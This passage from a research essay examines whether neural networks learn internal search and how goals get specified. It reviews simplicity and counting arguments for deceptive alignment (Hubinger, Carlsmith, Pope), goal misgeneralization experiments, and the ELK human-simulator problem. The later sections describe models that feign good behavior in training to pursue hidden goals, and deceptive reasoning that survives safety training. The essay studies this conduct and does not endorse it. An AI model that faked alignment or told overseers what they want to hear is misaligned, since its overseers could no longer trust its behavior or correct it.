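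In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved tiny networks to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. When the goal was always to detect a pattern on both sides, the networks ended up non-modular. When the goal kept switching between "both sides" and "either side", the networks developed a module for each half and a small final part that combined them. A later attempt to replicate this mostly failed, producing non-modular networks with both fixed and switching goals.

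Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, got modules on almost the same task without changing the goal, by penalizing connections. Without the penalty, evolution produced non-modular networks, so degeneracy was not enough to produce modules in this setting. When the researchers switched the goal once, the modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones. All the networks were tiny and had little room for free directions, and the experiment did not use gradient descent.

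*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) applied the same idea to gradient descent. It added a connection cost when training small networks on tasks such as modular addition, to make the networks more modular and easier to interpret. A connection cost is a separate pressure from degeneracy, so its success is little evidence of what degeneracy does by itself.

Modules might also exist in a form that is hard to see in the weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis, which replaces the individual units in each layer with combinations of units. The method leaves out combinations that never vary or never affect the output, and tries to choose the rest so that they interact as little as possible. They report that a variant tested in a follow-up paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), revealed sparse, modular and interpretable structure in toy models but was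 much less useful for large language models. The language models might not have been modular, or the method might have missed their modules. Its derivation assumes that activations and gradients vary independently, and it can't find more features in a layer than there are units.

The case for search also needs modules to be reused, because a network could be modular and still have a separate module for every task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) tested for reuse in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one part of the task. If the masks for two parts overlap, the network uses the same weights for both. They found that common networks often fail to reuse their modules. For instance, when a task involved adding two different pairs of numbers, a network tended to learn addition separately for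 each pair.

A network that learns addition twice may also learn planning more than once. The result fits the top rows of the table, where a few separate copies need no more parameters than a shared core. It doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of related tasks, where sharing would save far more parameters.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture but developed in different ways. Some evolved over many generations as people picked the images they found interesting, while gradient descent trained the others to reproduce the finished image. The evolved networks tended to represent each aspect of the picture once, separately from the others. The trained networks had what Kumar and colleagues call fractured entangled representations, in which the network splits a single concept into disconnected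 pieces and mixes unrelated concepts together.

Gradient descent found a tangled solution here, although one with more separation and reuse existed. This is evidence against a strong bias toward separation and reuse, at least in small networks trained on a single image. However, training a network to draw only one picture doesn't reward it for being able to reuse its parts. The comparison also doesn't show which kind of network has more free directions, so gradient descent may have found the tangled solution because it was more degenerate or because it was easier to reach.

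## Whether search saves parameters in a network of fixed depth

The break-even count includes the search core once, however often the network runs it. A programmer would count a subroutine that way, because a program can call the same code many times. But an ordinary neural network passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. This limits how much the network can search, and it may also multiply the parameters that search needs.

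### A fixed budget of computation

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, accepts that the shortest program for a task is usually some kind of search, but points out that program length doesn't measure running time. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles to sort 20 items.

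A network can't run for that long. Vendrov describes a typical one as taking at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), and having only 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training selects the parameters that perform best within these limits, so any computation used for search is unavailable for a better direct policy. He doubts that gradient descent favors short programs strongly enough to make up for this, if it favors them at all.

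His budget comes to 5 billion multiply-adds. If checking one plan takes 100,000 of them, the network can check 50,000 plans. With three options per move, there are about 3.5 billion plans of 20 moves, so the network could check only about one in 70,000. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* similarly argued that a network might compare ten plans, or even a million, but that most of the work would then be coming up with good candidates.

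Vendrov allowed for exceptions. Randomized mazes, for example, have few regularities to exploit, so there may be no shortcut that beats searching, and a bias toward simplicity could then favor search. His argument also doesn't apply to control systems like a thermostat, which has an adjustable target temperature and acts on the difference between that target and the current temperature, without comparing alternative actions.

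### How an easier problem guides a harder one

Wentworth replied that efficient search checks very few complete plans. It uses heuristics to choose which subproblems to work on. It can generate those heuristics itself through problem relaxation, which means first solving the problem without most of its constraints. That solution then guides the search as the planner adds the constraints back.

The route-finding algorithm A* shows how much work this can save. Suppose the exit of a maze is 20 squares east of the start, with no walls nearby, and each move goes one square up, down, left or right. A search that spreads out evenly marks all 841 squares within 20 steps. A* instead uses a formula that works for any exit. It adds the distance already traveled to the straight-line distance still to go, which estimates the length of a route through that square, ignoring walls, and always continues from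 the square with the lowest total. The total is 20 for squares on the direct route and higher everywhere else, so A* visits only 21 squares.

In a network of fixed depth, however, this saves the wrong resource, because such a network can do a lot of work in parallel but has few serial steps. One layer can mark all the squares at a given distance at once, so the even search takes 20 rounds. A* also takes about 20, because each choice depends on the one before, and it takes 200 if walls lead it into dead ends and it has to visit 200 squares.

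Subproblems are more useful here. Two searches that start from opposite ends of the route can meet after ten rounds. A network could also keep a table of which pairs of squares are within one step of each other, use it to find the pairs within two steps, then four, and so on. Six rounds would cover every route of up to 64 steps. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can determine whether two points in a graph are connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. But for a maze of 1,000 squares, the table would have to cover a million ordered pairs, which take up 125 kilobytes at one bit each, more than Vendrov's whole memory budget.

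Vendrov called the argument about general-purpose heuristic generators strong. He said Wentworth's post had moved him substantially toward expecting A*-like processes inside networks despite their computational overhead, and he added a note about it to his own post. He still thought the compactness argument was wrong for current machine learning, partly because he believed training favors small weights rather than short descriptions. So he changed his mind because of the argument that search can be worth the extra computation, rather than the argument that it fills more of parameter space.

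He also agreed that the usefulness of subproblems favors search, but only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. In 2022 he noted that this condition excluded the popular transformer architectures.

### Storing the same step ten times

Suppose a search runs the same step ten times, and the step takes 1,000 parameters. A program stores the step once and runs it in a loop. In an ordinary network, the result of each step goes to a later layer with different weights, so that layer needs its own copy of the step to run it again. The search therefore needs 10,000 parameters in an ordinary network, but 1,000 in a network that shares weights between steps.

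An ordinary network could set all ten copies to the same values, but this wouldn't free any parameters. Each copy still has to be right, and changing one doesn't change the others to match. (A transformer does share weights between different positions in its input. If each square of the maze is a separate position, one copy of the step can mark the neighbors of every square. The network needs another copy for each round, not for each square.)

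Storing a separate copy of a step for each time it runs can reverse the result of the break-even count. In that count, the search core used 50,000 parameters, each goal added 50, and each specialized rule used 1,000. If the core is a step that has to run ten times, a network without weight sharing needs 500,000 parameters for it, and the break-even point rises from 53 tasks to 527. At 200 tasks, search would need 510,000 parameters and the rules only 200,000. Sharing weights restores the original count. It saves no parameters on single-step rules, because the network already stores each of those only once.

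Shared weights do need to be more precise. *Loop-μP* (2026), which analyzes how to train networks that reuse a block of layers, finds that the block's updates add up in the same direction across passes, whereas those of separate layers point in independent directions. If an error of *w* in one weight adds *w* to the output each time the step runs, ten runs add 10*w*, and the loss rises by 100*w*² instead of *w*². The weight's window is then a tenth as wide, so each parameter takes about 3.3 more bits to specify, or 3,300 more for the whole step. Sharing still saves far more than that, because the 9,000 parameters it removes would take about 90,000 bits to specify with a million training examples.

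Weight sharing doesn't answer Vendrov's objection about computation. Adding layers normally adds both computation and parameters, and *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes sharing as a way to separate the two. But running one block ten times still takes as long as running ten different blocks. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) makes the same point about generating text, where each pass through a shared block must wait for the previous one.

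### Written reasoning and looped transformers

Two developments since 2022 have weakened the assumption that a transformer uses each layer only once. One is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) says that reasoning in large language models has become largely synonymous with chain of thought.

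A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the same weights for every token. If a model has 50 serial steps per token and writes 1,000 tokens, its reasoning can be up to 50,000 steps long without extra parameters. The text also serves as additional memory, so the model could store a search step once and run it at every token, as long as it can write down the search's progress. But a search that has to finish before the next token appears still needs a separate copy of the step for each round.

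The other development is the looped transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block. It keeps intermediate results as internal values instead of writing them out. The idea dates to the 2018 Universal Transformer, and researchers have recently applied it to language models with billions of parameters. Sesodia and colleagues cite a proof by Saunshi and others that each loop can simulate one step of chain-of-thought reasoning.

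Both kinds of system therefore meet Vendrov's condition for favoring search, which is that the system uses the same weights repeatedly, though an ordinary language model reuses its weights only between tokens.

### Looped and ordinary networks on planning tasks

If storing copies makes search hard to learn, looped networks should do better than ordinary ones on tasks that need many similar steps. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with a path-following task. The network receives a shuffled list of links that form a ring of 16 nodes, a starting node, and a number of hops from 1 to 15. It must output the node reached after that many hops. Each node has only one way forward, so the task tests the repeated step in a search but not the choice between routes.

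The looped network ran a block of four layers eight times and had 3.22 million parameters. The ordinary network had 32 separate layers and 25.72 million parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs solved the task at each learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

| Learning rate | Looped network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
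| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both networks took about 329 minutes to train on the same hardware, so sharing parameters reduced their number but not the training time. The ordinary network found a solution in four of five runs at the middle learning rate, so it can clearly represent one. Its failure at the highest rate could be a problem with the training procedure, unrelated to parameter-space volume. The two networks also differed in their starting values, and only the looped one received a signal indicating which pass it was on.

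On a ring of 32 nodes, the looped network learned the first six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the other two. The ordinary network never learned more than one hop.

Sesodia and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current node from the networks' internal values. In most runs, the looped network advanced about one hop per pass if it had enough passes, and several hops per pass if it didn't. On four-hop questions, the ordinary network that solved the task showed no progress in its first 25 layers, and then all four nodes became readable between layers 26 and 30. We can't determine from the probes whether those layers contained four copies of the same step or did something else.

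In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. It requires planning because the player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers compared an agent that runs one block up to 16 times (0.5 million parameters) with an agent that has 16 separate copies of the block (about 8 million). The looped agent solved roughly twice as many levels. On 20 robot-manipulation tasks, which need less planning, the average success rates were almost the same, at 69.7% and 68.5%. We would expect this pattern if sharing parameters mainly helps with repeated planning steps.

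The looped agent seemed to compute a mixture of search and heuristics. A probe could predict the agent's next push correctly 50% of the time after one pass and 75% after 16. For the sixteenth push ahead, accuracy rose only from 27% to 30%, compared with 16% for a probe that saw only the puzzle. The agent therefore had a rough long-range plan after one pass, and used the remaining passes mostly to improve the next few moves. In the levels it solved, it also used more passes on harder positions, from about six with one push remaining to more than ten with 19 remaining.

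An agent can also reuse its weights from one move to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban agents that carried their internal state over to the next move with agents that started afresh each time, using about the same amount of computation per move. The agents with a carried state did better at all three budgets and gained nothing from more than two to four layers. Without a carried state, the performance of agents with the largest budget was still rising with depth at 16 layers. Two-layer agents with a carried state began with less complete plans than four-layer ones but caught up within a few moves. Reusing a few layers can evidently replace some of the separate layers that planning would otherwise need.

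Repetition also made a large difference to a network that Davis and colleagues trained to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles. It has 0.8 million parameters and runs four layers 16 times. With a single pass, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%, and a single-pass network still did worse with four times as much training computation. But a single pass also means less depth, so this comparison can't tell us whether separate layers would have done as well as shared ones. (A hand-written program also calls the network repeatedly. After any call that neither solves the puzzle nor reveals a contradiction, it picks an undecided cell at random and fills in the digit that the network rates highest. Much of the reuse, and some of the search, therefore takes place outside the network.)

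However, sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the network repeats one procedure. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow eight links in a graph over six or eight passes, and found that a single model could use different algorithms on different passes. A shared block could hold several specialized procedures and switch between them, so good performance from a looped network doesn't by itself show that it has learned general search.

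### Performance and degeneracy

These experiments measured performance and what probes could read from the networks, but none estimated basin volumes or learning coefficients. The argument from degeneracy compares two solutions in the same parameter space, whereas a looped network and an ordinary one have different parameter spaces. To test the argument, researchers would have to find a search solution and a heuristic solution in a looped network, compare their volumes, and do the same in an ordinary network.

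Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, trained two networks to predict the last item in short artificial sequences. One ran its single attention layer once, and the other ran its layer three times. They used the Hessian to track how sharply the loss curved in different directions. Both networks soon mastered the easy sequences, but only the looped one kept improving on the hard ones, from 44.65% to 54.72%.

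The single-pass network quickly settled in a region where most curvatures were near zero and the rest were similar in size. In the looped network, the curvatures first shrank, then spread out as larger ones appeared. Gong and colleagues conjecture that looping produces steep, V-shaped valleys, and that bouncing between the walls helps training move along the valley floor.

"Steep" refers only to the largest curvatures, so this result doesn't show that looped networks have smaller basins. By the paper's definition, a V-shaped valley also has some curvatures barely above the cutoff for flat directions, and those make a basin wider. The comparison also holds the number of stored weights fixed and varies the number of passes, so it doesn't compare a shared step with separate copies. The two networks reached different accuracy, so their curvatures were measured at solutions that don't fit the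 data equally well. The task also involved neither planning nor a goal.

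## The parameter cost of specifying a goal

The break-even count is based on a guess that search needs 50 parameters to specify each goal. A higher number would weaken the case for search. The number of parameters a goal needs also affects which goal a network ends up with, because if several goals fit the training data equally well, degeneracy favors the one that constrains the fewest parameters.

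### Three ways to fill a goal slot

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, has a search process and a goal slot.

Direct encoding puts the whole intended goal in the slot, which here means a detector that recognizes doors of every design from every angle. A simple proxy needs only a detector for red. A pointer needs no detector because it connects the slot to a concept of a door that the network already has elsewhere.

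| Way to fill the slot | Parameters that must be right | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the intended goal | A full door detector inside the slot | Only the search process and its inputs |
| Encode a simple proxy | A detector for red | Training data in which red things and doors coincide |
| Point to a concept | The connection from the slot to the concept of a door | That concept, in a form the search can use |

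The pointer takes few parameters only because other parameters encode the concept. If the network needs the concept anyway, for instance to predict what happens when a door opens, it must have those parameters whatever the slot contains, so they cancel out of the comparison.

A pointer can also lead to a proxy. A network that represents both "door" and "red" could point to either one. "Red" then loses most of its advantage, because the slot doesn't have to contain a detector for either.

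### Three models with the same training score

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares the complexity of such goals. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger assumes that the designers keep adding mazes where a proxy like "reach something red" fails, until a model can do well only by understanding exactly what they want. He describes three kinds of model that would get a perfect score.

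An internally aligned model has the intended objective written directly into it. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever its own model of the world represents as the thing its designers want. A deceptive model has a long-term goal of its own, such as collecting gold coins forever. It understands that it is in training and does what the designers want for now, so that it can get its coins later. (Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the text to find out what God wants, and Blaise Pascal is afraid of going to hell.)

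To rank them, Hubinger divides each model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. All three need the same understanding of the world and the same ability to plan, so he compares only the objectives. The internally aligned model has to specify the designers' objective in full. The corrigibly aligned model has to specify only the simplest pointer that leads to the right thing in every training situation. The deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is simplest. He concludes that it is the least complex of the three if the designers' objective is complicated enough, followed by the corrigibly aligned model. (He also argues that a huge number of goals would motivate deception, which raises the separate question of summing volume over many goals.)

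Hubinger argues that the deceptive model is the simplest, even though it has to work out what the designers want and then decide to do it. His reason is that the model does this work each time it runs, which takes computation but doesn't require more parameters. He accepts that this makes it slower than the other two.

The corrigibly aligned model also needs parameters to specify its pointer. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the first thing it sees is a person. Similarly, a model could point to "whatever this person says" or "whatever this computer has stored". If training includes cases where these differ from what the designers want, the model needs a more precise pointer. Hubinger expects refining the pointer to take many training steps, while turning an existing proxy into a long-term goal would be a short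 modification.

He says it is unclear whether training would favor deception by 10 bits or by 10,000. With a million training examples, each effective parameter corresponds to about 10 bits, so these figures are equivalent to about one and one thousand effective parameters.

### How much a simpler goal could save

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith tried to bound this difference, starting with direct encoding. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. Even if a deceptive model's goal took only one parameter, the model would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of its total.

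Carlsmith then argues that the real saving is much smaller. A deceptive model also needs a concept of honesty, because it has to represent what its trainers reward. The relevant comparison is therefore how many extra parameters it takes to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. If a network has 2^50 concepts, 50-bit labels are enough to tell them apart. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an average concept would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

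Carlsmith also questions whether complex concepts take more parameters to point to. The Japanese idea of *wabi-sabi*, the appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than pleasure. But once a network represents both, making either one the goal could take the same number of additional parameters. *Wabi-sabi* would take more if the network kept its concepts in something like a database, with the simple ones first. Pleasure might be at location 15, which takes 4 bits to write, and *wabi-sabi* at location 125,355, which takes 17. He sees no clear reason why a network would store concepts in this order, and he has doubts about the idea that a network has a goal slot.

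Dividing the saving by the size of the network understates its effect on basin volume. The division makes sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters that training can use for something else, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing. But the size of the network cancels when we compare basin volumes. With a million examples, a saving of 50 effective parameters amounts to about 500 bits, or odds of 10^150 to 1. As with search and heuristics, though, this advantage mainly breaks ties between goals that fit the data equally well.

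One reason to think that pointing to the training objective takes few parameters is that the objective may be simple. Carlsmith mentions that Hubinger and coauthors described minimizing next-word prediction error as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If so, a deceptive model trained on that objective would save few or no parameters by having a long-term goal instead.

If training selected strongly for the simplest long-term goal, a network trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing the amount of hydrogen in the universe, because hydrogen happened to be a simple concept. Carlsmith is skeptical of this prediction. One way to avoid it is to suppose that concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals. But the intended objective and the reward matter a lot in training, so they should then be easy to turn into goals too.

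Someone in Hubinger's audience asked whether a model could point to the reward signal. Hubinger replied that it might, but that "the reward signal" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of certain transistors. He thought the simplest pointer would more likely involve something familiar in the model's picture of the world, such as people.

### What a pointer costs in bits

The number of effective parameters a pointer requires depends on its form. Suppose a network represents a million concepts and the goal slot selects one by its number on a list. Specifying that number takes about 20 bits, which is equivalent to about two effective parameters when there are a million training examples.

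Specifying a concept by its number on the list takes 20 bits, regardless of the amount of data. With 10^12 examples, constraining a single parameter also takes 20 bits, so choosing the concept is equivalent to constraining only one parameter.

In a real network, which probably has no numbered list, a concept might correspond to a direction in one of the layers, meaning a particular weighted combination of the layer's units. If the layer has 4,096 units, the slot needs 4,096 weights to read the concept. One of these numbers sets the overall strength of the signal, and the other 4,095 specify the direction. If all 4,095 have to be right, the pointer takes about 41,000 bits, roughly 2,000 times as many as a number on a list.

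The pointer takes far fewer bits to specify if nearby directions also work. We can calculate the number of bits from the share of all directions that lie within a given angle of the right one. If the share is one in 1,024, for example, the pointer takes 10 bits.

| Largest angle that still works | Cost in bits | Equivalent effective parameters with a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06° | 40,800 | 4,100 |
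| 30° | 4,100 | 410 |
| 60° | 860 | 86 |
| 80° | 95 | 10 |
| 85.7° | 20 | 2 |

A pointer 80 degrees away from the right concept can still identify it, because almost all directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. If the million concepts lie in random directions, the pointer overlaps with the right one about twice as much as with any other. At 85.7 degrees, it overlaps with the right concept roughly as much as with the closest wrong one, which is why specifying a direction to within that angle takes as much information as choosing from a list of a million.

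The pointer can be less accurate if the search tolerates more noise. If all directions in the layer were equally active, a pointer that was off by 80 degrees would get only 3% of the variance in its signal from the right concept, so it would work only if few concepts were active at the same time. Unused dimensions could also reduce the number of parameters needed. If the layer's outputs span only 500 dimensions in training, at most 500 independent combinations of the weights matter, even for an exact pointer.

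These figures range from 2 to about 4,100 effective parameters per goal. The 50 used in the break-even count is within this range, but so are values above the 1,000 parameters of a specialized rule, at which search would never break even.

### Why a cheap pointer can miss

A language model that learns from people's ratings of its answers would have use for the concepts "what people want", "what raters approve of" and "what gets a high reward". If it selects a goal from a list, each of these takes 20 bits to specify, so the parameter cost gives no reason to expect the intended goal over the other two.

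Loose pointers also separate similar concepts poorly. Suppose the directions for "what people want" and "what raters approve of" are 10 degrees apart. A pointer 80 degrees from one is almost certainly between 79 and 81 degrees from the other, so it would point to a blend of the two. Separating them requires constraining only about one more parameter, but training will do this only if the data contain cases where the two concepts differ.

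In those cases, the ratings may favor the wrong concept. When a rater overlooks a mistake in a convincing answer, the rating fits "what raters approve of" better than "what people want". Suppose this happens once in 10,000 ratings, and each case adds 1 nat to the loss of a model that aims at what people want. A million ratings then favor approval by 100 nats, equivalent to about 14 effective parameters. More ratings of the same kind would increase this advantage.

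The network may also have nothing suitable to point to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer and cannot observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. A network may use different variables to model the world, so the problem is to find which of them, or which functions of them, correspond to the ones people care about, if any do.

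Doors probably have a close match, but the nearest equivalent of a friend's happiness might be a complicated function of thousands of variables. The goal slot would then have to contain a translation as well as a pointer, and the translation could take as many parameters as encoding the goal directly.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a similar problem in question answering. A network predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Another component, the reporter, learns to answer questions about the vault, such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the right answers in training, but only for situations they can judge.

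The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which finds the network's information about the diamond and puts it into words. Or it could learn to be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would say. If people judge every training case correctly, the two give the same answers in training. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the simulator that it is still there.

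Simplicity doesn't reliably favor the translator. The translator's complexity depends on how differently the network and people represent the world, so it may grow as the network becomes more sophisticated, whereas the simulator's depends on how people reason, which doesn't change with the network. If the network already has a good model of human observers, the simulator might need little more than a pointer to that model.

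### Which goal training selects

Researchers have trained networks on tasks where a simple cue and the intended one agree, then tested them on cases where the two disagree. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) also measured how many parameters each cue needs. The training pictures showed simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation always predicted the same one of three labels, so a network could get every picture right by using any one of these features. The test pictures mixed the features, so an object might have the color that went with one label and the shape that went with another.

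All three types of network relied mainly on color. Two relied on it almost completely and did no better than chance when the right answer depended on any other feature.

To estimate how many parameters each cue requires, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn it. Color took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weren't enough to learn orientation fully. If all of these parameters are constrained, color needs 3,400 fewer than size, an advantage of about 34,000 bits with a million examples. The volume argument would therefore predict that networks rely on color in practically every run.

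They also moved trained networks away from a solution, retrained them, and recorded how far they could move a network before it switched to another cue. By this measure, color had the largest region, followed by shape, size and orientation. Size needs fewer parameters than shape but had a smaller region, so parameter counts don't fully explain how large the regions are. The experiment measured the regions from which training leads to a solution, which is different from measuring basin volume. The networks classified pictures, which doesn't require search, so the parameter counts are closest to the number needed to encode a proxy or an intended goal directly.

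Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning agents could keep their abilities in new environments but pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the learned goal was even simpler than the apparent preference for color over shape. They trained 100 agents in a smaller version of the maze, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

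An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow object by looking at only the red or only the green channel. If it uses green, it will go for a green line and ignore a red one. When the background was black, the agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. Using either channel should take about the same number of parameters, so we would expect chance to decide between them. An agent's preference between red and green lines only partly predicted its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, explaining 56% of the variation.

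The channel account also allows rare exceptions. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

In the best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still headed for the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent got it only for collecting the coin.

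Langosco's team could prevent this by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tested how far this remedy extends in three environments. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and chests usually outnumber keys, so collecting as many keys as possible is a good proxy. The share of training levels in which the proxy fails ranged from 0.001% to 10%.

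With ordinary training, the mouse learned the intended goal when the proxy failed in about 1% of training examples in the dish environment, but needed around 10% in the other two. This is surprising if we think of training as Bayesian learning. Suppose that the proxy fails in 1% of a million examples and each failure lowers its log-likelihood by 1 nat. The resulting 10,000 nats would offset a saving of about 1,450 effective parameters. Either the proxy saves more parameters than that relative to the intended goal, or ordinary training doesn't make full use of the evidence against the proxy. Training for much longer made the mouse slightly more robust in the dish environment, which suggests that stopping early is part of the explanation.

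Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a proxy can survive approximate training whatever its complexity. If an agent's score in each level is between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly and fails in 1% of levels can pass. Their remedy is to choose training levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. In the cheese-and-corner maze, all the versions of this remedy they tried taught the intended goal, even when levels where the proxy fails made up only 1% of the underlying mix. But with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

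More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite of a preference for color. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, some on one goal and others on two in succession. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairs, which included colors and shapes that had never been goals. The choices were fairly consistent. A ranking calculated from three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it would pick more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

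Shape usually influenced these choices more than color. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. But one of the networks that relied on color in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment was also convolutional. How much a network's parameters must be constrained to use a cue may therefore depend on details of the pictures and the task, and we can't assume that a feature that seems simple to people will constrain them least.

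The agents that trained on two goals also kept some of their preference for the first goal's features. This doesn't necessarily count against the degeneracy argument, because the later mazes often contained no object with those features. In those mazes, a leftover preference wouldn't have affected the loss, so there was no training pressure to remove it.

Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences quite well with a model that has only ten variables, one for each color and shape. A version that ignored the first stage of training did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. A Bayesian learner that saw the data from both stages would also reach the same posterior regardless of their order. However, when two goals shared a feature, reversing the order could change an agent's preferences considerably, which a difference in basin volume can't explain.

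## Whether many possible goals add up to more volume

A deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins or hydrogen, and behaving well in training would still help it achieve that goal later. If a million such goals would each lead a capable planner to behave perfectly in training, a million versions of the deceptive model would get the same training score. Their volumes add up, so together they might fill more of parameter space than models with the intended goal, even if each version fills less.

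This is the counting argument for scheming, which Carlsmith splits into a strict version and a hazy one. In the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers get a high reward. In the hazy version, to which Carlsmith gives more weight, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it.

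In terms of degeneracy, the claim is that part of the goal slot's content can vary without affecting the loss. Replacing "gold coins" with "hydrogen" would change what the model does after training, but not its behavior during training, which determines the loss. An honest model doesn't have this freedom, because its good behavior depends on what the slot contains.

### What the extra reasoning costs

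Pope points out that a similar argument would show that most image generators draw a llama in their early layers, erase it, and then draw the requested picture, because there are many possible llamas and only one direct route to the picture. The mistake is to count the direct network only once. Its early layers don't have to do anything in particular, so their parameters can take a vast number of values. Drawing any llama requires working circuits, which rules out far more parameter settings than the variety of possible llamas adds.

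He applies this to deception. A deceptive model has to hold some goal *x*, reason from *x* to the conclusion that it should do well in training, work out how to do well, and then do it. An honest model needs only the last two steps. The first two need their own circuits, which constrain parameters and reduce volume. If those circuits take 1,000 effective parameters, then with a million training examples they reduce the log volume by about 10,000 bits, and it would take 10^3,000 separate goals of equal volume to offset this.

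However, a capable network may need a planner anyway. If it already plans routes and schedules, it can use the same planner to work out that good behavior now will lead to more gold coins later. Hubinger's comparison relies on this, since he assumes that all three of his models share the same ability to plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Pope. He argued that asking what goals a very powerful AI would have already assumes that it can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities among networks no longer matters.

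Whether one planner can do both jobs depends on the architecture. The model has to conclude that it should behave well before it can plan how. A network that runs each layer only once would need a second copy of any circuits that both stages use, so the penalty Pope describes would apply again. A looped network, or a language model that writes out its reasoning, can use the same circuits twice.

Pope doubts that networks acquire a hidden general planner on top of the flexible reasoning they learn from examples. In 2023 he cited evidence that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" didn't learn that "B is A". He argued that a model that can't make this inference is unlikely to infer from an arbitrary goal the details of what its trainers reward. He expected better training methods to fix this failure, but still took it as a sign that models' hidden inferences lag behind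 their visible abilities. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which makes it easier to assume that such a planner exists, but its existence wouldn't settle whether a model would use it for a hidden goal.

Hubinger has cited experiments in which he and his colleagues trained language models to reason deceptively in writing before answering, then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but survived in large ones. One critic objected that the researchers had directly trained the models to be deceptive, so the experiments can't show whether deception would develop by itself. The experiments also didn't measure volume. The large models may have kept their deceptive reasoning because nothing in the safety training pushed them away from it, even if they were in a small region of parameter space.

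### A list of goals or a set of free directions

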